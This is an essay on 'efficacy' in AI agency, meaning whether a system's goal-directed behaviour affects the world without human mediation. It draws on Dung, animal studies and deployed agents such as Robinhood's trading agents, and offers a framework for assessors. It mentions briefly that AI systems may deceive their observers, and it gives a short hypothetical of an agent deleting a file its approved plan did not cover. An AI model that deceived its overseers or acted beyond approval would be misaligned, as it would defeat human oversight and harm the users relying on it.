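# Efficacy in AI systems: how to judge whether a system affects the world without human mediation

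## What efficacy means and how it differs from autonomy

Efficacy is the ability of a system's goal-directed behaviour to affect the world without someone else's mediation or intervention. The term comes from the philosophy of agency, the capacity to act. It entered the study of artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers disagree about which AI systems have agency, and to what degree. Even a very intelligent system has no efficacy if its behaviour affects the world only through someone else's actions.

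Two systems for investors might analyse the same market data and both recommend buying $200 of Ford stock. The advisory system shows the recommendation on a screen, and a customer who agrees with it places the order. The trading system places the order itself. The two systems may use the same model, but only the trading system has efficacy with respect to the trade, because the advisory system changes nothing in the market unless a person acts on its output.

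Since the autumn of 2026, one product has been able to trade with or without human approval. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that the American brokerage Robinhood gave its roughly 29 million customers access to trading agents that run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents carry out plain instructions such as the Ford purchase. They also run "Loops", which are standing instructions to check the market every morning, for example, and trade when certain conditions hold. Customers can require an agent to get their approval before each transaction. Roberts presents this as a safeguard that customers opt into, whereas PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) describes approval as the default. Either way, one setting determines whether the agent's orders reach the market without human approval, and changing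 it does not alter the model or its knowledge of finance. Efficacy is therefore a property of the system as people have set it up, and cannot be judged from the model alone.

In this definition, mediation means a step between a system's output and its effect that someone else must carry out or allow. A person who places the order on the system's advice is mediating, and so is one who taps "approve", though that takes much less effort, because in both cases nothing happens until the person acts. Intervention means that a person corrects, stops, helps or takes over from a system that is already working, as when a customer wakes up and cancels a Loop halfway through its trades.

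### Dung's account of agency

The definition comes from the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, who declines to treat agency as a single quantity. Dung gives each system a profile, a point in a space of five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them in the face of disturbance.
- Autonomy: it sets itself going and, at higher levels, owes its behaviour more to learning than to what its designer built in.
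- Efficacy: its goal-directed behaviour affects the world without someone else's mediation or intervention.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, and it has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching for what they later make possible.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, for which, Dung proposes, it is enough to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on one's reasons and revise them.

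Under this scheme, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems will therefore have no overall ranking. This matters little, because people often want to compare systems on only one dimension.

The efficacy dimension reflects the idea that a being is more of an agent if its behaviour does not need others' support to matter. Dung grades efficacy by what the human has to do. A system has no efficacy when the human controls the environment, acting on information the system presents. This is true of the advisory system and of any language model that only outputs text. Efficacy is low when the system itself exerts control but a human supervises, corrects and assists it. Dung also rates a videogame AI's efficacy as low, because its world is only virtual. Efficacy is high when a system acts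 directly and successfully on the physical world to achieve its goals, with no human assisting or monitoring it. Animals have high efficacy, as would robots that needed no help.

These grades combine how much a human takes part with what kind of world the system acts on. A game character that nobody watches scores low because its world is virtual, while a machine tool under an attentive supervisor scores low because a human is involved. The trading agent is harder to grade. A Loop that trades overnight while its owner sleeps has no one monitoring it, but a brokerage account is hardly a physical object, so the agent cannot score high if the grades are taken literally. It seems better to read "virtual" as "simulated", because a move in a game changes nothing outside the game, while a brokerage order transfers property.

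### In, on and out of the loop

Dung describes the grades in terms that engineers, soldiers and lawyers also use. A human is in the loop when nothing happens until a person acts on the system's output or approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself but a person watches and can step in. Humans are out of the loop when no one has either role. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on military AI, reports much the same general usage, distinguishing direct human involvement, human oversight of an otherwise automated process, and human absence. Leaving aside the complication about virtual worlds, a system has no efficacy with a human in the loop, low efficacy with a human on the loop, and high efficacy with humans out of the loop.

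For these terms, Dung cites *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* by Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019), who use them slightly differently, to describe the state of a driver. A driver who physically controls the car and monitors the driving situation is in the loop. One who has handed over control but still monitors is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues add that these are levels of engagement along a continuum.

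If we carried that usage over unchanged, a self-driving car's efficacy would rise from low to high when its supervisor began to daydream, even though the car itself had not changed. This makes some sense, because efficacy is a relation between a system and the people around it, and a supervisor who is not looking cannot correct anything. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) treats weapons the same way. It defines human-on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override them, but it counts such a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

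### From directness of impact to efficacy

Dung took the idea of efficacy from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which names four characteristics that tend to increase the agency of an algorithmic system, particularly in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without being told concretely how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions "affect the world without mediation or intervention by a human". Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained for a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning covers making decisions that depend on one another over time or making predictions over a long horizon.

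Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the references and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and looks through related work online without the user's intervention.

Dung's concept of efficacy is Chan and colleagues' directness of impact with two changes. One is that Dung writes "someone else" where Chan and colleagues wrote "a human", partly because their characterisation covers only algorithmic systems, while Dung's must also fit animals and people. This change can affect how a system is classified. Suppose a second AI system, and no human, must approve each of a trading agent's orders. The agent's impact is direct in Chan and colleagues' sense because no human mediates it, but whether the agent is efficacious in Dung's sense depends on whether the approving system counts as "someone".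 Dung refers to "another being, typically a human", which leaves open whether an AI system could count. For working out whether humans can still stop a trade, Chan and colleagues' earlier wording is more useful because it refers specifically to humans.

Dung also requires the behaviour to be goal-directed. For Chan and colleagues, goal-directedness is one characteristic among four, and a system could in principle have a very direct impact without it. Dung argues that a system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to score above zero on any of the other four dimensions, and that a system without it is not an agent. Dung's example is a robot that selects its movements at random. Dung concedes that, strictly speaking, such a robot might behave autonomously and efficaciously, since it depends on nobody to move or to have effects. But its behaviour would have no systematic purpose, and real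 independence from outside control arguably requires having goals of one's own and pursuing them independently.

This argument is more convincing for autonomy than for efficacy. It is odd to say that a machine runs its own affairs when it has none, but the random robot can still knock over a lamp without human mediation. A better reason for the condition is that, without it, landslides would score high on efficacy, and a measure of agency with that result would not be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that, in a very broad sense, things act on each other whenever they enter into causal relations, and that agency in this sense is virtually everywhere.

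The condition is also easy to meet. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dung holds that a system has a goal when attributing the goal helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. This doesn't require consciousness or anything like a human desire. A chess program has goals in this sense, because its behaviour is sometimes easiest to predict by supposing that it is trying to capture the opponent's queen. A pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state that it continuously seeks out or maintains.

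Requiring behaviour to be goal-directed does, however, exclude some harmful events. If an electrical fault makes a robot arm jerk sideways and injure a worker, the arm has affected the world without human mediation, but the jerk was not part of any goal-directed behaviour, so it adds nothing to the arm's efficacy. Anyone interested in harm will have to record such events separately. Side effects of goal-directed behaviour do count, because the definition does not require the effect to be the goal. If a trading agent's purchases push up the price of a thinly traded share, that effect counts even if nothing in the agent's instructions concerned the price.

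### Four combinations

Dung holds that the four dimensions other than goal-directedness are conceptually independent, so a system could score high on any of them and low on the rest. They could still correlate strongly in practice, and developers who want a system to run by itself will often want it to affect the world without human mediation too. But all four combinations of high or low autonomy with high or low efficacy have real or realistic examples.

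A cat is high on both autonomy and efficacy. It is autonomous because it hunts without being prompted and acquires new preferences over its lifetime, and it has efficacy because it catches the mouse with its own claws.

A language model without tools is low on both efficacy and autonomy. It produces nothing until someone prompts it, and the text it produces changes nothing further until a reader acts on it. Dung's example of a system that needs prompting, ChatGPT, is now partly out of date. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, includes a ChatGPT Agent, and it covers only systems that can choose tools and have write access to a computer. ChatGPT without tools is still a good example.

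Dung's example of high autonomy without efficacy is people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate with their eyes but cannot otherwise move. They think, learn and form plans as other people do and score high on every other dimension, but they depend on others to change anything around them. Dung notes that paraplegics, by contrast, have many ways to affect their surroundings directly. Efficacy in this sense is narrow. A locked-in patient who directs a carer by eye movements can get a great deal done, but this is influence rather than efficacy because the carer carries out the actions.

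An industrial welding robot can have the remaining combination, low autonomy and high efficacy. Suppose a worker switches it on each morning, and it follows a routine its engineers wrote, correcting its path whenever a part is slightly out of place so that the seam comes out right. It starts nothing by itself and learns nothing, but it joins steel all day with nobody helping or watching. The correction matters because a robot that only replayed fixed movements would, like the pocket calculator, have no goal and hence no efficacy.

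### The dispute over the word "autonomy"

Chan and colleagues use "autonomy" differently from Dung. They write that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency. They use the roboticist George Bekey's definition of autonomy, "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time", and say it corresponds most closely to directness of impact in their own framework, with some overlap with the other three characteristics. Autonomy in their sense is therefore mostly what Dung calls efficacy, so they would rate the welding robot as highly autonomous even though it has little autonomy in Dung's sense.

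Most of the literature uses "autonomy" to mean operating without human involvement. Human Rights Watch defines a robot's autonomy as its ability to operate without human supervision. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and uses "efficacy" more broadly than Dung does, for an agent's causal influence on its environment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Even Dung describes a being as autonomous to the extent that it functions on its own, "without intentional intervention by an outside observer", a phrase that would describe efficacy nearly as well. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician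 Relationship* (2026), which applies Dung's account to medicine, gives only this phrase as the meaning of autonomy and leaves out self-starting and learning, which distinguish autonomy from efficacy.

Dung draws the line better elsewhere in the paper, saying that we can observe how far a system relies on others to initiate activity and how far it relies on them to affect the world. Autonomy concerns help that comes before the behaviour or steers it, and efficacy concerns help that comes between the behaviour and its effect. This distinction sorts most cases, but not that of a driver who seizes the wheel from an automated car, which changes both the steering and the effect. It also leaves open how far back to look for the start of an activity. A Robinhood Loop trades every morning without a new prompt, and in that respect it is more like an animal than a chatbot. But a customer had to switch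 it on once, as with an alarm clock that goes off every morning.

Treating autonomy as operation without a human keeps to ordinary and engineering usage, and it leaves one fairly plain question, which is whether the system needs a person. But it groups together two very different kinds of dependence. A system that does nothing until someone prompts it and then acts unchecked needs a person, and so does a system that works unprompted but can only make recommendations. Chan and colleagues leave "autonomy" off their list of four characteristics because they think the term combines distinct phenomena. Yet none of the four captures whether a system starts acting on its own, a curious gap given that philosophers widely agree that agency involves the agent initiating action. Their reason for denying agency to factory robots also fits the list poorly. They say the robots stay within the factory and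 affect only the intended product, but this concerns how far the effects reach, which directness of impact, as they define it, does not measure.

Later papers define these properties differently. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) kept the four characteristics but softened directness to "little to no human mediation". Its successor, by Staufer and colleagues, has separate criteria for autonomy (operating with minimal human oversight) and environmental interaction (the power to change things through tools), and cites Chan and colleagues for both. Feng and colleagues make a similar distinction. They class seeking approval under autonomy and modifying an environment through tools under agency, so an agent with many tools that keeps consulting its user has more agency and less autonomy than one that runs calculations unsupervised in the background. This distinction suits developers, who make decisions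 about tools and approvals separately. Efficacy in Dung's sense requires both the tool and the freedom to use it, so an agent with full write access has no efficacy if its user must approve every step.

Dung's distinction is more useful for describing what has changed in a deployed system. If a Robinhood customer switches off approvals, the agent's efficacy rises and its autonomy stays the same. If the customer replaces single instructions with a Loop and leaves approvals on, the agent becomes somewhat more autonomous but no more efficacious. The two changes call for different precautions, and Dung gives autonomy and efficacy separate roles in an argument about existential risk. The drawback is that Dung gives "autonomy" a different meaning from its common one. When manufacturers or campaigners call a machine "fully autonomous", they are usually describing its efficacy, which leaves open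 whether it learns or ever starts acting unprompted.

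## How animals, robots and AI systems compare

Dung holds that all animals have efficacy, which makes them the natural standard of comparison. Every other living thing also has it in a minimal form. Even bacteria prefer certain states to others, move about, and affect the world without human intervention. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, describes the larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan. The larva still swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable spot on a coral reef to anchor itself.

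As Dung acknowledges, efficacy does little to distinguish animals from one another, because every living thing has some. It is more useful for distinguishing artificial systems, because some have efficacy and others have none. An animal's brain is connected to muscles, and no known animal is limited to giving advice. Engineers can connect the same program to a screen, a motor or a brokerage account, with or without a person in between.

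Even a bacterium can affect the world without human mediation. Dung's definition is stricter because it excludes mediation by "someone else", and many animals depend on someone else who isn't human.

### Animals that get results through others

A newly hatched common cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest with its back, then stays in the nest for weeks while its foster parents bring it food. The chick has efficacy with respect to the eggs but not with respect to finding food. This example is consistent with Dung's claim, since the chick does at least one thing by itself. But a single score for the whole animal would hide the difference, so it is better to judge efficacy separately for each effect.

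Amazon ants, of the genus *Polyergus*, stay dependent as adults. Their workers use dagger-like mandibles to raid the nests of other ants and carry off the young. The captives grow up in the raiders' nest and do its work, including feeding the raiders, who cannot feed themselves. This dependence can change the genome. Jongepier, Séguret and colleagues (2021), in *Convergent Loss of Chemoreceptors across Independent Origins of Slave-Making in Ants*, sequenced eight ant species that represent three separate origins of this way of life, and found that slave-makers of different origins had lost chemoreceptors, the proteins ants use to smell and taste.

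According to *Enslaved ants*, a review of the subject, colonies of some other slave-making species, in the subgenus *Raptiformica*, function successfully without slaves, which only add to the workforce. Captives work both in these nests and in nests that depend on them, so an observer would have to remove the captives to learn which colonies need them. Whether a colony manages alone also depends on whether the captives count as part of it, since the colony and its captives together feed themselves.

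This is a problem for Dung's view that we can tell how far a system relies on others' intentional assistance by observing it, because help that a system merely uses can look exactly like help that it needs. Dung makes an exception for AI systems that deceive their observers, but that exception doesn't cover the ants, which don't deceive anyone.

Apes sometimes use a person where they might have used an object. Gómez's chapter *The emergence of intentional communication as a problem-solving strategy in the gorilla* (1990) describes a chimpanzee in Wolfgang Köhler's experiments of the 1910s that failed to work out that it could push a box under a goal hanging from the ceiling. Instead, it took the human observer by the hand, led him under the goal and tried to reach it by climbing on him. The observer could have walked away, so the attempt depended on him staying.

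Gómez (2010), in *The Emergence of Eye Contact as an Intersubjective Signal*, measured this difference by observing Muni, an infant gorilla hand-reared in a zoo nursery. Muni learned to use objects as tools, for example by leaning a pole against a wall and climbing it to reach a door latch. Her success rate with tools rose from 0% to 90% in five months. She also learned to use people. At 13 months she tried to push them around like furniture, at 20 months she nudged them gently and waited, and at 29 months she looked them in the eye while leading them by the hand. People helped her less than 40% of the time at every stage, but the way they refused changed. When they didn't help with her early attempts, they mostly ignored her. Once she made eye contact, they were more likely to tell her "No", and sometimes they fastened the latch more tightly.

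Gómez's explanation is that the result of using a tool depends on the user's skill, while a person's response depends "ultimately upon her will and assessment of the situation". Muni's keepers would not hand over forbidden food or a researcher's notebook however well she asked. She was only one gorilla, and some of her requests could not have succeeded, so the gap between 90% and 40% does not measure how much less effective people are than poles. But the explanation helps to identify mediation. If a system's results depend on what somebody else is willing to do or permit, that person is mediating. Because people can refuse to help, Scientific American's *Dogs, But Not Wolves, Use Humans As Tools* blurs this distinction when it calls dogs that turn to people tool users.

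### The same problem with and without a person

Dogs are the best-studied example of an animal that turns to people when stuck. *A Simple Reason for a Big Difference* (Miklósi, Kubinyi and colleagues, 2003) compared pet dogs with wolves hand-raised from the fourth day of life. The animals learned to get meat by opening a bin and by pulling a rope to draw the meat out of a cage, and the two species were equally fast. The experimenters then secretly fixed the lid or the rope in place and gave each animal two minutes. With the bin, five of seven dogs looked round at the human, compared with two of seven wolves. With the rope, seven of nine dogs and two of seven wolves did so. Since no animal could succeed in these final trials, they show where dogs and wolves look when stuck, but not what either can do alone.

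Yirka (2015) reports in *Wolves found to be better at problem-solving task than domesticated dogs* that Monique Udell of Oregon State University tested ten pet dogs, ten shelter dogs and ten human-raised wolves with a plastic container they could open. To get the sausage inside, they had to hold the container down and pull a rope on its lid. They tried it alone and with a familiar person standing by. Alone, eight wolves, one shelter dog and no pet dogs succeeded. With the person there, eight wolves and one pet dog succeeded, but no shelter dogs did, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Domestication Seems to Have Made Dogs a Bit Dim*. In both conditions, then, 80% of the wolves and 5% of the dogs succeeded. Animals that had failed both times tried once more while the person encouraged them. Four shelter dogs then opened the container, but only one pet dog did.

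Udell suggested that the dogs' behaviour could reflect a "generalized dependence on, or deference to, human action", but the success rates alone don't establish dependence. Dogs did no better with a passive person in the room than without one, and nobody opened the box for them, so the experiment didn't measure how much they would have benefited from active help. The species differed most plainly in effort. Science News Explores' *Wolves beat dogs at problem-solving test* reports that wolves spent about 90% of each two-minute trial on the box, while dogs touched it for at most 5% of the time.

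Two later experiments also point to persistence. Rao, Bernasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task*, tested 17 dogs and 12 wolves that had grown up under similar conditions at a research centre in Austria. They left a ball or a pipe full of meat in the animal's enclosure, with no way to get the meat out and no human present. Every wolf in the analysis tried to get at the food, whereas three of 17 dogs never handled the ball and five of 15 never handled the pipe. Wolves also kept trying for longer. Neither the presence of a person nor a different upbringing can explain these differences. Rao and colleagues think wolves are more persistent because they fail at most of their hunts and have to keep trying, while dogs mainly scavenge.

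Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2020), in *Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task?*, tested whether dogs look at people to ask for help. They put food under four bowls, one of which the dog could not move. Twenty Austrian pet dogs faced the bowls with a person nearby, with a cardboard figure of a man, with a plain sheet of cardboard, and alone. The dogs kept trying the fixed bowl for about as long in every condition, although they should have given up sooner with a person there if they were counting on help. Free-ranging dogs in Morocco, which had no experience of people helping them get food, were just as persistent as the pets. Lazzaroni and colleagues conclude that dogs in this situation give up first and then look at whatever is most noticeable, which is usually the human.

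*Disentangling help-seeking and giving up* (Hirschi, Mazzini and Riemer, 2022) cites several studies in which dogs communicate with people to request a reward. But when a stuck dog looks at a person, that is poor evidence that it needs a person's help.

The design of these experiments is their most useful feature for assessing a machine. The assessor gives the system the same problem with a person present and with nobody there, and checks whether the outcome changes. The assessor could usefully add a condition that Udell left out, in which a person carries out or corrects some of the steps. If a system succeeds only in that condition, it depends on the person for the result.

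Encouragement should be tested in separate runs because it is a different kind of help. The shelter dogs that succeeded after encouragement still opened the box themselves. Similarly, a coding agent may stop halfway through a job and finish it once its user types "continue". The user restarted the agent but did not mediate between its actions and their effects. In Dung's terms, this is a limit on the agent's autonomy rather than its efficacy.

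Udell always gave the dogs the encouraged trial last, so practice may account for some of their improvement. An assessor can avoid this problem with an AI system by starting every run from the same saved state, with no memory of earlier attempts.

In another respect, the design needs changing, because an AI agent can fail at its task and still affect the world without human mediation. A dog that fails leaves the box shut, but an agent that fails to refund the right customer may refund the wrong one. The assessor should therefore record everything the system changed, as well as whether it did its job.

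### Paralysis and "diminished agency"

On Dung's account, people with locked-in syndrome lack efficacy, and Dung accepts the uncomfortable consequence that they "have diminished agency". The account does not have this consequence for paraplegics. By Dung's rule for overall comparisons, a locked-in woman would have less agency than a twin sister who could move, even if they were equal on every other dimension.

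One can easily object that if the woman spells out with her eyes that she wants to sell her house, and her lawyer sells it, we would normally say that she sold her house. A prime minister also gets most things done by telling other people to do them, and nobody takes this as a sign of weak agency. Unlike the woman, the prime minister could make a cup of tea unaided, but it would be strange to judge who is an agent by that.

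Dung's account does not imply that the locked-in patient matters less. Some philosophers think that agency can give a being moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. Dung does not endorse this view, but considers which dimensions of agency would be relevant if it were true, and discusses goal-directedness, planning and intentionality. The patient has all three. Dung brings up efficacy only later, when discussing whether AI could threaten humanity.

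The woman's efficacy can also change even if her own abilities don't. Suppose she gets an eye-tracking computer that lets her switch on lights, open doors and send money. She then no longer needs anyone to do those things for her, although she still needs a carer to feed her. Her score depends partly on her equipment, just as a trading agent's depends on its approval setting.

These points answer the charge that the account devalues disabled people, but they make the phrase "diminished agency" harder to defend. If equipment can raise the patient's score, then she lacked a connection to the world, and saying so seems more accurate than calling her less of an agent. An assessor of AI systems does not need to settle this dispute, because whether a system needs someone else to produce a given effect does not depend on whether efficacy is part of agency.

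### From the factory arm to the language model

A welding arm can produce a finished seam without human mediation, even if it only replays fixed movements. An arm that only replays movements still lacks efficacy in Dung's sense, because it has no goal. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a looser standard, on which an agent must be distinct from its environment, actively regulate its interaction with it, and do so according to some goal or norm. Longin argues that rule-following programs meet these conditions as well as learning programs do, because successfully carrying out a built-in function counts as a goal. The replaying arm and Dung's pocket calculator would presumably meet them too. Longin considers this standard too loose to distinguish between artificial systems and proposes grades of agency instead.

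Mobile robots can act just as directly. Chai and Railton describe a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room by wandering at random, periodically checks the dust, and turns itself on or off accordingly. It cleans the floor without the owner's help. A driverless taxi needs a passenger to name the destination, but it then steers itself. Chai and Railton point out that such a car must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, with no time to consult a human controller. Some robots and cars have remote operators who help when the machines get stuck, and frequent help would lower the machines' efficacy.

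Game-playing programs also act without human mediation, as long as the game stays inside a computer. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself. Its efficacy is low, like that of Dung's videogame AI, because its moves change only the game. If AlphaZero plays a grandmaster on a wooden board and has no robot arm, someone has to move its pieces, and that person is a mediator even if they copy every move exactly.

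A text-only language model lacks even this small simulated world and depends on its readers for any further effect. Chai and Railton similarly note that people don't usually consider programs that recognise handwritten digits or predict protein structures to be agents, because these programs take no actions beyond predicting and categorising. But if a digit recogniser controlled the gates in a mail-sorting machine, it could send a letter to the wrong bag without anyone reading its output.

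Language models with tools work in much the same way. The model still produces text, but some of it specifies an operation and its details in a fixed format, such as "buy", "Ford" and "$200". Ordinary software reads this text and performs the operation, a step that a human reader used to perform. The software then returns the result to the model, which uses it to generate its next output.

Dung's claim that language models lack even minimal efficacy applied only to models "not augmented in some way". Many are now augmented, including Robinhood's trading agents and the agents in Staufer and colleagues' survey. In 2026, Chai and Railton write that AI systems already make financial trades and regulate potentially dangerous industrial processes. So it is no longer safe to assume that a product built on a language model has no efficacy.

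But not every model with tools has efficacy. A search tool only returns information for the user to act on. If a tool can send money, the grade depends on who must approve or monitor the payments, as with Robinhood's agents.

A model can also control a robot. Vision-language-action models take in camera images and a written instruction and produce commands for the robot's motors. Such a robot can pick up a cup without a person having to read and carry out the model's instructions, as a text-only model would require. Its grade depends, like any other robot's, on how much people supervise and assist it.

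On Dung's scale, with "virtual" taken to mean "simulated", the cases compare as follows.

| Case | Effect | Step that needs someone else | Efficacy for that effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge larva | Settling on a reef | None | High |
| Cuckoo chick | Throwing out the other eggs | None | High |
| Cuckoo chick | Finding food | Foster parents bring it | None |
| Amazon ant | Capturing other ants' young | None | High |
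| Amazon ant | Feeding itself | Captive ants feed it | None |
| Gorilla with a pole | Reaching a latch | None | High |
| Gorilla leading a person | Opening a door | The person must agree to open it | None |
| Wolf with Udell's box | Getting the sausage | None | High |
| Pet dog with Udell's box | Getting the sausage | None known; most dogs stop trying | Unclear, since failure does not show dependence |
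| Person with paraplegia | Most everyday actions | None for many of them | High for many of them |
| Person with locked-in syndrome, no equipment | Moving an object | A carer moves it | None |
| Welding arm that corrects its path | Joining steel | None | High |
| Welding arm that replays fixed movements | Joining steel | None | None, because it has no goal |
| Robotic vacuum cleaner | Cleaning a floor | None | High |
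| Chess program on a computer | Winning a simulated game | None | Low |
| Chess program at a wooden board | Moving a piece | A person moves it | None |
| Text-only language model | Buying shares | A reader places the order | None |
| Language model with tools, approval required | Buying shares | A person approves the order | None |
| Language model with tools, person watching | Buying shares | None, but the person can step in | Low |
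| Language model with tools, nobody watching | Buying shares | None | High |

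## Setting the boundary and tracing each path to an effect

In the comparison above, a language model's efficacy in buying shares ranged from none to high, depending on its tools and on who had to approve the order. An assessor therefore has to decide what is being assessed, and which kinds of outside help count, before looking at what it does. The assessor can then trace each output to its effects and mark where a person has to act.

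### The unit is the deployed system

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, divides an agent into four components. The model supplies the intelligence, and the harness consists of the instructions and guardrails it works under. The tools are services the model can use, such as email or expense software. The environment is the product and network in which the agent runs, along with the files and websites it can reach from there. In Anthropic's example, an agent files the receipts from a business trip. The model can read a receipt without tools but needs the right one to file it, and the harness may require the user's confirmation before the model submits anything. Users can also set a permission for each kind of action, so an agent may read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation.

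All of these changes leave the model as it was, so tests of the model alone would not distinguish between very different products. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that most of the agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index rely on a few underlying models. The same product may also need people less in use than it did in development. The AI Agent Index rates the autonomy of business agents, meaning how far they work without a user's involvement, at levels 1 to 2 during design and levels 3 to 5 once customers deploy them.

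*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls, the instructions that a model sends to its tools. Anthropic could see that a customer's agent had ordered a financial trade, but not whether any money moved or whether a person later reviewed the order. A model provider's records are therefore not enough, and the assessor also needs access to the organisation that uses the agent.

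A deployed system consists of a model and the tools, permissions, software and staff that an organisation uses to put it to work. The description has to include the staff because whether the system has efficacy depends on what they do. But to judge whether the system needs a person to complete an action, the assessor has to draw a second boundary around the software and machines alone. If the clerk who approves payments counted as part of the system, no payment would need anyone outside it, and any office with a chatbot would count as having efficacy.

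Wider boundaries suit other purposes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, count football teams and governments as agents, which makes sense for studying what a government can achieve. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, include the user who sets the task and authorises actions in the agentic system, because they study how abilities emerge when simple agents interact with people and with one another. Neither boundary would help to determine whether the AI can affect the world without the people.

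### Which help counts as mediation

Every system needs some kind of help. Engineers build it, a utility supplies its power, technicians repair it and somebody gives it a task. Someone may also have to approve its actions or carry them out. These can't all count as mediation, or nothing would have efficacy, including animals. A cat is born to a mother, fed by its owner and treated by a vet, but it still catches mice itself.

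Gómez's observations of Muni suggested that a person mediates when a result depends on what that person is willing to do or permit. This test is too broad, because a power company could also refuse its services. Dung's definition concerns the step from behaviour to effect, so the person's help must come after the system's output and before the effect. The person must also be able to let one output through and hold another back. A customer who approves each of a trading agent's orders can stop the order for Ford stock and let the next one pass, but the power company can only shut down the agent altogether.

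By this test, building, powering and maintaining a system are background conditions, as birth, food and medical care are for animals and people. Approving an action or carrying it out for the system is mediation. The distinction depends on what the person does, not on their job. A technician maintains the system by restarting a crashed server, but mediates a payment by re-entering it by hand after it fails.

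Giving a task is also a background condition, because it comes before the output. Chai and Railton point out that a user may find it difficult or impossible to specify every plan and sub-goal in advance, and that an AI agent lets the user give only the end goal. Someone who tells an agent to file the receipts has not chosen its actions or carried them out. By contrast, a person with a remote control chooses every movement of a toy car. No one acts between the car's motor and the floor, but the car has no efficacy because it pursues no goal.

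When an agent asks for help in the middle of a task, the user's reply may or may not count as human mediation. In Anthropic's example, the expense software flags a hotel charge that exceeds the nightly limit, and the agent asks whether it should fetch the company's expense policy from a shared drive. The user mediates that step by giving permission. If the agent had asked which trip a receipt belonged to, the user would not have mediated the step, because the answer would only have given the agent information for its next output, as a more detailed task description would.

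One approval can also cover many actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Plan Mode in which the user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan before anything happens, and that approval mediates every effect in the plan. But if the agent then deletes a file that the plan did not mention, nobody has allowed the deletion. An "always allow" permission is different because the user grants it before there is any particular output to refuse. It is part of the background, like an employee's standing authority to sign for small purchases.

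Some steps count as mediation under the test even though people need them too. If an agent sends a paper letter, a postal worker mediates the delivery, because they have to carry the letter and could lose or withhold it. In such cases the assessor can either grade a nearer effect, such as getting the letter into the post, or note that a person in the system's place would need the same help.

### When the approver is another AI system

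Dung's wording leaves open whether a second AI system that must approve each action counts as "someone else". Feng and colleagues define their levels by the role of a user who may be "human or AI", so an agent could be closely supervised under their scheme with no person present.

The approving system could arguably count as a mediator. If a chess program has goals, as Dung holds, then so does a program that reliably blocks overspending, and the trading agent cannot place orders without its approval. But a developer could then split a trading agent into one program that proposes orders and another that approves them. The proposing program would have no efficacy, even though the two together bought shares without human involvement.

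It seems best to use the deployment's boundary to decide whether a program that approves an agent's actions counts as a mediator. If one organisation runs both programs as a single deployment, the approver is a component, like a spending limit in the harness, and the assessor should grade the pair together. Claude Code already hands parts of its work to subagents, which are further copies of the model working in parallel, and it would be odd to treat each copy as a separate system. A bank's fraud-detection system that can refuse an agent's payment does mediate the payment, because it belongs to someone else and lies outside the deployment. The assessor should record that this mediator was a machine, since a reader might otherwise assume that a human could have stopped the payment. Because many products use the same few underlying models, the approver may also share the agent's model and miss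 the same mistakes.

### The case that no AI system acts alone

Everything so far assumes that efficacy belongs to an individual system, once we have drawn its boundary. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject the parallel assumption about agency. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people ascribe in the course of social life, not a property we can locate in an individual and measure. Its two sides are flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control and design one's behaviour and to anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, ask for reasons, and invoke rights and duties. Both vary between a person walking, a person driving a car and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed. Of the six 1990s definitions of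 an AI agent they examined, only one included any element of accountability. They call it nonsensical to say that AI agency is "increasing", as Chan and colleagues do.

This argument applies easily to share trading, where it implies that an agent never buys anything alone. The agent's order buys shares only because an exchange matches it, a clearing house settles it and a court would enforce the result. If nobody recognised the purchase, the agent would only have altered some records in a computer.

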